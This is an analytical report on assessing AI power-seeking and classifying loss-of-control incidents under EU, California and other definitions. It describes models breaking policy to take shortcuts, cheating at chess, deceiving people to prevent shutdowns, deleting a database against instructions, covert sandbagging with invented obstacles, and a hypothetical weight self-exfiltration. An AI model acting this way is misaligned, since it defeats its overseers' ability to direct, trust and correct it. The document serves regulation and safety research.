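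Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that some results are alarming only because of the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver between the two. Nobody would cite this as evidence of existential risk, but they consider it equivalent to wavering between a maths task and a shutdown command.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticize a chess experiment that is often cited as evidence of power-seeking. Its researchers reported that o3 tried to cheat in 74% of games against a strong chess program and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. They counted unexpected moves as possible cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the conclusion for o3, which often tried to rewrite the board, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible or even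 unlikely in future models.

Some experiments fail because of how a single prompt is worded. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the instructions tell each agent that its primary goal is "to survive by maintaining your personal power". An agent that pursues power is therefore following instructions, so the test cannot show that agents seek power as a means to something else. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) announces a "scenario simulation", offers the model two choices and asks for both its superficial thoughts and its "true inner thoughts". This could easily prompt a model to write a character who has a secret.

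Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, using searches up to August 2025, and reached a similar judgement. They note that models in the 16-model study sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves, and that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal. But Anthropic's researchers thought the artificial setting might have led them to underestimate the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They gave none of the 19 studies their top rating for external validity.

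This verdict is somewhat more credible because three of the six authors, including the lead author, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The six also chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking results, and still found the evidence weak.

Role play is a reason to doubt that a behaviour will recur outside the scenario, but the behaviour could still do harm if it did. For example, a model playing a rogue agent can do damage if it holds real passwords.

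### A test with control conditions

Newer experiments are designed to remove these confounds. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven tasks set in simulated workplaces. In one, an agent has to fix a budget shortfall before a cloud service slows down. It can follow the official procedure or take a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Software checks what the agent changed in the workplace, so the scores do not depend on anyone's interpretation of its reasoning.

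Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The average combines conditions with very different results. The counts below are calculated from the rates Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published, with 210 runs in each condition.

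| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague policy | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it is useless for the task | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

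In 18 of the 86 cases, the policy allowed what the model did. Where the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2%. When the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in nearly 18% of runs. The overall rate of 5.1% depends on the mix of conditions tested, so a company should not quote it as the likelihood of such behaviour in real use.

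Other recent results are harder to compare with this one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and others that also found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, although the rates were very sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged the model to act independently. They describe *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 benchmark of instrumental goals, as a hybrid test of capability and propensity, so a high score could mean either that a model can pursue such goals or that it tends to.

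OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to stop other AI systems from being shut down, without being instructed to. This could matter a great deal for oversight, but it does not clearly support instrumental convergence, which explains why an agent would keep itself running, not why it would protect another system. To count the behavior as power-seeking, an assessor would need to know how the other system's survival helped the model with its own goal.

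### Four questions for an assessor

These disputes suggest four questions to ask of any experiment that claims to show power-seeking:

1. Did the behaviour serve some further goal? To find out, researchers can make it useless for the task and see whether it stops.
2. Does it persist across different goals? A single task can show only the narrow kind of instrumental convergence.
3. Does it vanish when the instructions are clear? If it does, ambiguity is the likeliest explanation.
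4. Does it appear outside tests?

*Instrumental Choices* answers the first question well. Models took the permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. In a separate review of the logs, AI models judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts toward the assigned task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. The models seem to have taken shortcuts to pursue a goal, which the user had set.

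The answer to the second question is less clear. The seven tasks had different objectives, but three produced 73 of the 86 cases. Each task also had its own shortcut, so a high rate could be due to the goal or to an unusually tempting shortcut. A better test would keep the workplace and the shortcut the same and change only the goal. Thorstad also makes the theoretical point that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A behaviour that helps with many single goals may therefore not appear in an agent that has to balance several.

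On the third question, clarity helped but did not prevent every shortcut. Vague policies raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14, yet the highest count came from a condition with a clear prohibition. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then re-ran the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy, spelling out the prohibition in the prompt, and giving them an official way to report that they were stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but ambiguity cannot explain every case, because some agents referred to the rule in writing and then broke it.

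The last of the three remedies is the most useful to a developer. An agent that can finish its job by reporting a problem has less reason to get around it, and the agents reported it in 14 of the 18 runs. This fits the theory that an agent's behaviour depends on what it has to give up by complying.

The fourth question cannot be answered in a simulated workplace. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained a clear sign that the model suspected a test. This is encouraging, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. The tasks were also short, with no real users and no lasting consequences.

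A signatory of the EU Code that got these results for its own model could fairly report a propensity to break rules that keep the model from finishing a task. The results fit under "misalignment with human intent", which the Code lists as a propensity, whether or not they show power-seeking. It is less clear whether they do. In one published example, an agent moved 500 credits to cover a shortfall of exactly 500. By Carlsmith's definition, it gained a resource in a way its designers had not intended, but it took no more than the task needed. An agent that took extra credits for later, or that gathered credits under several unrelated goals, would be evidence of a more general tendency.

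The assessor would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since rates ranged from zero to 17% among models available at the same time. Testing all ten models costs only about $300, and the code is public. Evidence from outside the laboratory takes longer to collect. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and an assessor could search those records for the same shortcuts in real work.

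## Classifying an incident when the definitions disagree

An assessor who searches a model's records for shortcuts may find a more serious problem, which the company must then classify. The classification depends on which text the company applies. The same event can require a report to the EU within five days but no report to California.

### Three real cases and two invented ones

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to change anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, use this case to test definitions of loss of control.

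In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

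In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as research to make models more capable.

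The other two cases are invented. In the escape case, a frontier model copies its weights from secure storage to outside servers and runs there for three weeks, until investigators remove the last copy. The episode costs $40 million, and nobody gets hurt. In the dependency case, a government agency can no longer work without an AI system that has never disobeyed anyone but that nobody at the agency understands.

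| Test | Deleted database | Claude's website actions | Astra's poorer work | Invented escape | Invented dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 Report | No | No | No | Yes, while nobody knew how to remove the copies | Yes, as passive loss of control |
| February 2026 Report | No | No | No | Probably not, at $40 million | Set aside in a footnote |
| EU Code: definition | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Probably, if the agency cannot switch it off |
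| EU Code: deadline | 15 days if it seriously harmed property | None | None | Five days | 15 days if it infringes fundamental rights obligations |
| SB 53: "evading the control", as a risk to assess | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, if far worse harm is foreseeable | No |
| SB 53: access to weights | No | No | No | No, nobody got hurt | No |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk materialises | No | No | No | No, the cost is too low | No |
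| SB 53: loss of control | No, nobody got hurt | No, nobody got hurt | No, nobody got hurt | No, nobody got hurt | Only if it injures someone |
| SB 53: deception | No | No | Possibly | Only if the model deceived its developer | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Disobedience that people can stop

Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* exclude the three real cases, because they define loss of control as requiring a system to be outside anyone's control. In each case, people could end the session, cut off internet access or switch the model off, and Anthropic did suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Stix and colleagues also exclude the database case, because regaining control was simple.

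The EU Code is harder to apply because its definition of loss of control only requires that people lose the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Read literally, that covers an agent that deletes a database against instructions. Stix and colleagues reject this reading because they found no concrete loss-of-control scenario in the AI literature with consequences that small, and because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the loss of a database could hardly be.

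Their argument from the literature is weak because people who write about the future of AI have little reason to publish a scenario about a lost database. The absence of such scenarios is therefore poor evidence of what the Code's drafters meant. The argument from systemic risk is better, but it limits only which risks matter. A small incident can still be an instance of loss of control, even if the Code exists to prevent much larger harms.

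A better reason for doubt is that "reliably" describes a rate, which one deletion does not establish. If a company decided in advance that its agent must never destroy data against instructions, one deletion is enough. Otherwise, an assessor would want to see a pattern. On that reasoning, Claude's website actions are a stronger candidate than the database deletion, because Anthropic found several cases with something in common.

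Astra is the strongest real candidate. OpenAI measured a systematic gap between the work it asked for and the work it got. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI could direct an earlier version of the model better, which fits the Code's word "losing". OpenAI also had not found the exact cause, which makes it less certain that OpenAI could reliably modify the behaviour. Inventing obstacles is deception under the Code's glossary if it systematically gives staff false beliefs.

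OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An open refusal need not be a loss of control, because a developer can train a model to decline some work and tell people so. The problem here was that the model appeared to be trying to do the tasks instead of openly refusing them.

### What starts a clock, and what doesn't

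The Code's definition and its deadlines classify the real cases differently. The deleted database is the most likely to trigger a deadline, as "serious harm to property", but a company would have to decide whether lost data is property and how much loss is serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. A cautious company can report anyway. Under a recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

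Claude's false tip caused none of the listed harms. It was plausibly a near miss, because police who believed the tip could have pursued an innocent person. An EU deadline would have done little to reduce the delay that angered the police, because it starts running only when a company learns of its model's involvement.

Even a large disruption can fall outside the Code's shortest reporting deadline, two days, which applies to critical infrastructure only when the disruption is serious and irreversible. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage that ended the same day. Unlike Replit's agent, this one may not have broken any explicit instruction. Bollinger and colleagues say the system was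 working as designed.

Under SB 53, none of the real cases comes near the thresholds for harm. A database counts as property, because AGORA's copy of the statute includes "intangible property", but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. It is less clear whether a fall in a company's share price counts. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an exclusion for lost equity value, but AGORA's copy of the enacted text does not include it. A lawyer could argue that if a company lost more than $1 billion in market value after an AI incident, that was a loss of property. That seems a stretch, since the shareholders still own their shares, but the drafters once thought it worth ruling out.

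SB 53 might not apply to the police tip. Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and if training it took no more than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model under the law. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

Astra is the only real case with a serious chance of being reportable in California, through the deception test. Inventing obstacles for OpenAI's staff looks like a deceptive technique. The matched coding tasks might count as an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, but what staff saw in their own work would not. It is less clear that the deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but this does not show that it was hidden from them. The case is stronger if the neglected task was to build a safeguard. A developer that relies on its models for safety research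 would also find it hard to deny that catastrophic risk had increased, although a gap of six percentage points on coding tasks may not be a material increase.

OpenAI could reasonably decide either way. It would be wise to write down its reasons, because an agency or a court may later ask when the company discovered the incident.

### Why California might never hear about the escape

The hypothetical escape is easy to classify under the EU Code. Nobody could shut the model down for three weeks, so people had lost one of the abilities in the Code's definition of loss of control. The five-day reporting deadline expressly covers "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". If the developer learns of its model's involvement on the second day, its first report is due by the seventh, two weeks before investigators remove the last copy.

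The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an incident as resolved only once the company has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so removing that copy is not enough on its own. The 60-day period for the final report starts when the incident is resolved.

A company could still dispute the five-day duty, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out security breaches. If the model damaged other people's property, the event probably meets the definition anyway. The company has a better argument if the whole $40 million loss consisted of its own lost sales and spending on investigators.

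In California, the same facts fail every reporting test except possibly the one for deception. Nobody got hurt, which rules out both the weights test and the loss-of-control test. Even if the whole $40 million were property damage, it would be 4% of the amount needed for a catastrophic risk to materialise. The developer may have to report the escape if the model forged its logs to get out, but has nothing to report if the model left through an unguarded connection, even though the developer's security was worse in that case. The state might then learn of the escape only from a large developer's next summary of its internal risks.

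The two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* also differ here. Under the January 2025 wording, the escape is a loss of control for as long as nobody can see how to find the copies. It would not be one if the response team knew where the copies were but needed three weeks of court orders to remove them, because the path to regaining control would be clear. The February 2026 wording depends on whether regaining control was "extremely costly". That cost excludes the damage the model did in the meantime, so perhaps only a few million of the $40 million is relevant. A company that earns $500 million a year could afford even the full sum.

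### A dependency with no date

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has the broadest definition of the set and covers every case except the dependency. Each of its seven items describes something an AI system does, such as deviating from rules or subverting oversight. In the dependency case, the people have changed, while the agency's system does what they ask.

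Bollinger and colleagues describe a related threat, "institutional compromise", in which an institution legitimately deploys an agent that then optimises beyond its intended parameters. As the agent proves useful, people check its work less and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Bollinger and colleagues consider this a nearer-term priority than an agent that escapes and gathers resources, because today's AI systems already have the capabilities it requires.

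Nobody could say on which day the agency lost control. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" for this reason. Without a clear date, any rule with a deadline is hard to apply. Bollinger and colleagues suggest procurement records, budget allocations and regulatory filings as evidence of this kind of drift. In the invented case, the best available date might be that of the budget in which the agency cut the last staff who could do the work by hand.

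The bill's breadth causes a different problem for the other four cases. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss-of-control scenarios, but would not make developers report incidents. Developers who refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because almost every model sometimes acts against its instructions, the likelihood would be close to 100% for all of them and would not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The definition also doesn't distinguish Astra's covert underperformance from an open refusal to follow an operator's instruction, although the bill's separate term "scheming behavior" would, since it requires deception.

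### From 130 works to three degrees

Because the verdicts conflict this much, several groups have proposed scales instead of a single cutoff. Stix and colleagues first looked for a shared definition but did not find one. Some researchers reserve loss of control for AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some definitions concern control and others oversight, and they differ on whether people can recover. Definitions from other industries did not help. In aviation, the phrase can mean an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean somebody has lost radioactive material.

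They then reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government, looking for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. A scenario also had to fit at least one of four definitions: the Code's, the January 2025 Report's, the Singapore Consensus's or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's. That left 40, and they kept only the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two involve disruption of critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The other four cover war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and manipulation.

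Stix and colleagues sorted outcomes into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that deviations should not count as loss of control. This inference has the same weakness as the literature argument, because they selected works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and such works are unlikely to dwell on small failures. They also acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped those scenarios pass the last filter.

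The scale is still useful as vocabulary, although Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work, calls it "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Stix and colleagues also warn that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

### Working the formula

To place a scenario on their graph, Stix and colleagues convert its cost into a score from 0 to 100:

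score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The denominator is always log₁₀(550 trillion), or about 14.74. For the invented escape, log₁₀(40,000,000) is about 7.60, so the score is 100 × 7.60 / 14.74, or about 52.

| Cost | log₁₀ of cost | Score | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.00 | 20 | Deviation |
| $40 million | 7.60 | 52 | Deviation: the invented escape |
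| $1.4 billion | 9.15 | 62 | The line between deviation and bounded loss of control |
| $30 billion | 10.48 | 71 | The cheapest of the 12 scenarios |
| $550 trillion | 14.74 | 100 | Strict loss of control |

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points to the score, so the line is only about 10 points above the escape even though it represents 35 times the cost.

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused $1 billion in losses, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the assessment used $100 million. The same adjustment would make that $140 million, or a score of 55. The escape would be a deviation under either threshold, but a $500 million incident,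 which scores 59, would be a deviation only under the higher one. It is also unclear why a European regulator should use a threshold from an American assessment.

### One cost for two axes

The graph's two axes are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, because the literature rarely gives enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They argue that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more, and that the two measures are roughly equivalent for the 12 scenarios.

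Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. This may matter little for pandemics and extinction, where severe events are usually also hard to stop, but it works badly for incidents like the invented escape. The $40 million gives the escape a persistence score of 52, and the label "deviation" implies that it was relatively easy to contain, although containing it took three weeks.

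Two extreme examples, also invented, show the problem more clearly. In one, a faulty AI trading system loses $5 billion in an hour, and its operators then easily switch it off. It scores 66 on both axes and counts as bounded loss of control. In the other, an agent spreads to so many computers that nobody will ever remove it, but it does only $1 million of damage. It scores 41 and counts as a deviation. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* would classify only the second as loss of control, because the operators easily regained control in the first and nobody can regain it in the second.

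Measuring persistence in time would fix much of this. An assessor could record how long people were unable to stop the system and whether any copy might still be running. The escape would then be recorded as a $40 million event that lasted three weeks. Stix and colleagues invite better measures, and this one needs only an incident log. In the meantime, the label "deviation" is no reason for a compliance lead to relax, because a report on this incident could be due in Brussels within five days.

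### Scales built on warning signs and on responses

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grade warning signs instead of costs. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They track seven indicators:

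- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal)
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

There are five warning levels above a baseline of zero. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and harm is occurring at scale.

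Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the levels to describe overall risk, so they are an imperfect fit for a single event. Some of the criteria do concern single cases, but their wording needs to be clearer. The Level 4 criteria are separated by semicolons, with no indication of whether an event must meet all of them or just one. If measurable harm is enough, the deleted database reaches Level 4. If an event must meet every criterion, even a very dangerous escape could fail to qualify because such incidents are not yet widespread. A clearer alternative criterion for Level 4 is that a system can operate autonomously outside its intended parameters and actively undermines safety mechanisms. The invented escape plausibly meets this criterion, which would put it in the second-highest level on this scale but the lowest category on Apollo's.

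All seven indicators concern what an AI system does, so the dependent agency would register as Level 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss people gradually ceding their agency to AI, which they call loss of control "to" AI, but they did not design their indicators to detect it.

The US research organisation RAND defines loss of control without a scale. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The escape probably qualifies because the consequences only have to be potentially catastrophic, and a model loose for three weeks could have done far more than $40 million of damage. The deleted database probably doesn't qualify.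 Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the February 2026 definition and divides it into two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, responders need a plan. If it is impossible, no plan will help, and only work done beforehand is useful. Precautions such as human-operated physical shutdown controls for power plants could make recovery costly where it would otherwise be impossible.

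Gruetzemacher then separates adversarial incidents, where an AI system intentionally undermines control, from accidental ones, such as long-term dependence on AI. He classifies each incident by the response it merits. Class 0 incidents need only measures at a single facility. Class 1 incidents justify significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions, and Class 2 incidents justify emergency shutdowns of power or other critical infrastructure.

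| Case | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Deviation | Level 2, or 4 if measurable harm is enough | Probably not | Below loss of control ("sub-LOC") |
| Claude's website actions | Deviation | Level 2 | Probably not | Below loss of control |
| Astra's poorer work | No cost estimate to score | Level 3, for scheming and deception together | Arguable | Below loss of control |
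| Invented escape | Deviation, at 52 | Level 4 | Probably | Adversarial, Class 0 or 1, if "extremely costly" |
| Invented dependency | Depends on the cost | Level 0 | Only if serious harm could follow | Accidental, as "slow capture", if replacing the system is extremely costly |

Gruetzemacher's classes are the most practical for a response team because they depend on what the team would have to shut down. But they fit his chosen definition poorly. He chose it because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, yet Class 0 includes events that developers can "trivially" stop without outside help. He also includes overdependence on AI, which the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers only in a footnote.

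Gruetzemacher's distinction between adversarial and accidental incidents seems to require a finding about intent. If the escaped model copied itself only to finish an interrupted job, it would be hard to prove that it meant to undermine control. His reason for the distinction is that an adversary adapts to the response, while an accident stops once someone disconnects the systems involved. This suggests a more practical test, because responders can observe whether a model moves when they block a server, whatever its purpose.

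He also warns against relaxing containment too early, because an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on consumer devices and restart later. In the hypothetical escape, control returns after three weeks only if investigators have removed the last copy. If another copy starts up in the fourth week, the company will have to correct what it told the AI Office.

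## Checking the policy definitions against the theory

Most official definitions do not rely on instrumental convergence, a theory about why a model might escape. A response team doesn't need the theory, because it can shut down an escaped model without knowing why it escaped. The definitions still use parts of the theory, often altered, and leaving out the rest limits what a regulator can learn from these definitions.

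### What each text keeps

| Element of the theory | EU Code | SB 53 | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with goals | Dropped from the definition | Dropped | Dropped from the definition, kept in the account of misalignment |
| Most goals give an agent reason to seek power | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The means, such as self-copying or gaining resources | Kept, as possible sources of the risk | Mostly dropped, apart from evading control and oversight | Altered into a table of capabilities |
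| Power as a range of options | Named but undefined | Dropped | Dropped |
| Resistance to correction | Altered into something people can no longer do | Kept in "evading the control", dropped from "loss of control" | Altered in the same way as in the Code |

The EU Code matches the theory most closely. "Resistance to goal modification" is what an outsider would observe in an agent with Bostrom's goal-content integrity. "Self-improvement" covers what he calls cognitive enhancement, "power-seeking behaviour" overlaps with resource acquisition, and self-replication is one way for an agent to preserve itself. Technological perfection has no clear counterpart in the Code, unless creating better AI counts as one.

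The Code lists these items as separate things from which a risk "may" emerge and omits the claim that connects them. Bostrom grouped his five goals because each helps with almost any final goal, so an agent that pursues one has reason to pursue the others. A tester who relies on the Code alone and finds that a model copies itself has no reason to check whether it also resists retraining.

The Code also departs from the theory on corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues defined as an agent's disposition to let people alter it or turn it off. The Code uses nearly the same verbs, "modify" and "shut down", to describe what people are able to do. The two tests can give different results. A weak model that tries to dodge every shutdown and always fails is incorrigible, yet people still control it. Nobody can shut down a model on a satellite whose receiver has broken, even if the model is corrigible.

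SB 53's reporting test covers only the outcome, an injury caused by a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers more than its definition suggests, since it also describes a misaligned system that resists shutdown to keep pursuing a goal. According to a note under the table of capabilities in the same section, the entries describe only observable outputs and their effects. The note does not exclude goals, but it makes no assumption that AI systems are conscious or sentient or have subjective states.

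Two think tanks have stayed closer to the theory than the official texts have. Gruetzemacher mentions a 2026 framework by Whittlestone and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, whose conditions for loss of control are misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues track warning signs that include two of Bostrom's goals, restated as behaviour. Self-preserving behaviour means acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining outside resources "beyond authorized boundaries", for instance by gaining elevated permissions or recruiting human helpers. The word "unauthorised" serves the same purpose as Carlsmith's condition that designers did not intend the behaviour, and an investigator can check whether an action was authorised by consulting a list of permissions.

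### What the texts add

Harm thresholds come from law and have no counterpart in the theory. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that takes the option with more power counts as seeking power whether or not anyone is harmed.

The conditions about deployment are closer to a practical version of the theory than to another addition to it. Turner and colleagues measure power by what an agent can achieve from its current state. An internet connection or a payment account expands what a model can achieve, so a developer who removes one reduces the model's power in roughly the formal sense.

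The Report also covers cases where people deliberately direct an AI system to undermine control. Convergence is irrelevant in these cases, because someone who wanted that result gave the system its goal.

Plain malfunction is the most significant addition. Stix and colleagues name two triggers for a loss of control, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions would happen occasionally even if somebody solved alignment. The Code's definition covers both because it depends only on what people can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter. It puts loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, but separates it from today's unwanted outputs and describes it as involving AI systems that use their capabilities to undermine oversight.

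Uuk and colleagues distinguish "loss of control from power-seeking AI" from cases where a system is merely unpredictable. They review evidence only for the first, because recovery is harder when a system resists correction. None of the three official texts has separate terms for the two, but a drafter could borrow the distinction.

### Where the definitions came from

Shared phrases are some evidence that officials took the theory and simplified it. "Self-improvement" is weak evidence, because in 1965, four decades before Omohundro, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. "Resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking" are stronger evidence, since it is hard to see why anyone would list them without knowing the theory.

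Documented links also show that the drafters had the opportunity to borrow from the theory, though not that they did. The first two editions of the Report discussed the theorems on power-seeking. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of those editions, had co-written *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and Bengio worked on both the Report and the Code.

The worry is much older than the theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces it to Good, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Gruetzemacher traces it further back, to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing cited the one time he wrote about machines taking control. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people gave it when they wanted something else. The boat-racing program that California's legislative committee cited did exactly this, without gathering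 resources or resisting shutdown. The committee's GPT-4 example fits instrumental reasoning better.

The phrase "loss of control" may have a separate history again. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never used it, and they suspect that it is a recent label in AI. Other industries have used it for much longer:

- In car safety, it can mean a vehicle rotating away from the path its driver intended.
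- In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal information.
- In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction.
- In aviation, it can mean that a remote pilot is unable to command an unmanned aircraft.

The last of these is close to the Code's "reliably direct", but this similarity is not evidence of borrowing. A simpler explanation for the word "control" is that AI researchers already called alignment "the control problem".

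The Code's list of sources therefore probably comes from the theory, while the idea of people losing control of machines has older and more varied origins. So a lawyer interpreting the Code's "power-seeking behaviour" has good reason to consult Carlsmith, but little reason to read instrumental convergence into "loss of control" in SB 53.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed workers, audiences, voters and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that need weakens. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people in well-paid work. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have less to lose by neglecting everybody else. *Reframing AI Loss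 of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kulveit's description of the result, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Every model in this scenario might do exactly what its developer intended. Uuk and colleagues treat that kind of alignment as enough to guarantee control, and for the developer it is. Citizens could still lose their influence, because the developers and their customers would direct the models towards other ends.

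Instrumental convergence has some relevance here. Competing companies have reason to gather money and influence no matter what they sell, so the theory may describe the companies better than the models they use.

The official definitions mostly don't cover gradual disempowerment. The Code refers to people losing the ability to shut down "a model", and in this scenario each operator could still switch off its own model. The Code's definition would arguably apply if "ability" covers collective decisions. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, and one of his examples is a society that cannot agree to turn its AI systems off. SB 53 would require an injury or a single incident with catastrophic harm, and a decline over decades has no such incident. The 2026 Report sets passive loss of control aside.

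Chin and colleagues also describe work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who in 2024 distinguished three ways that AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only domination clearly requires AI to exercise power over anyone, so a definition based on power-seeking would cover at most part of the subject.

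Gradual disempowerment is a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the words, but a developer's risk assessment is a poor tool for dealing with it. A company cannot tell by testing its own model whether a country still needs its workers, and withdrawing that model would change little if competitors offered the same thing. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, which is work better suited to a statistics office than to a compliance team.

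### Whether the change does harm

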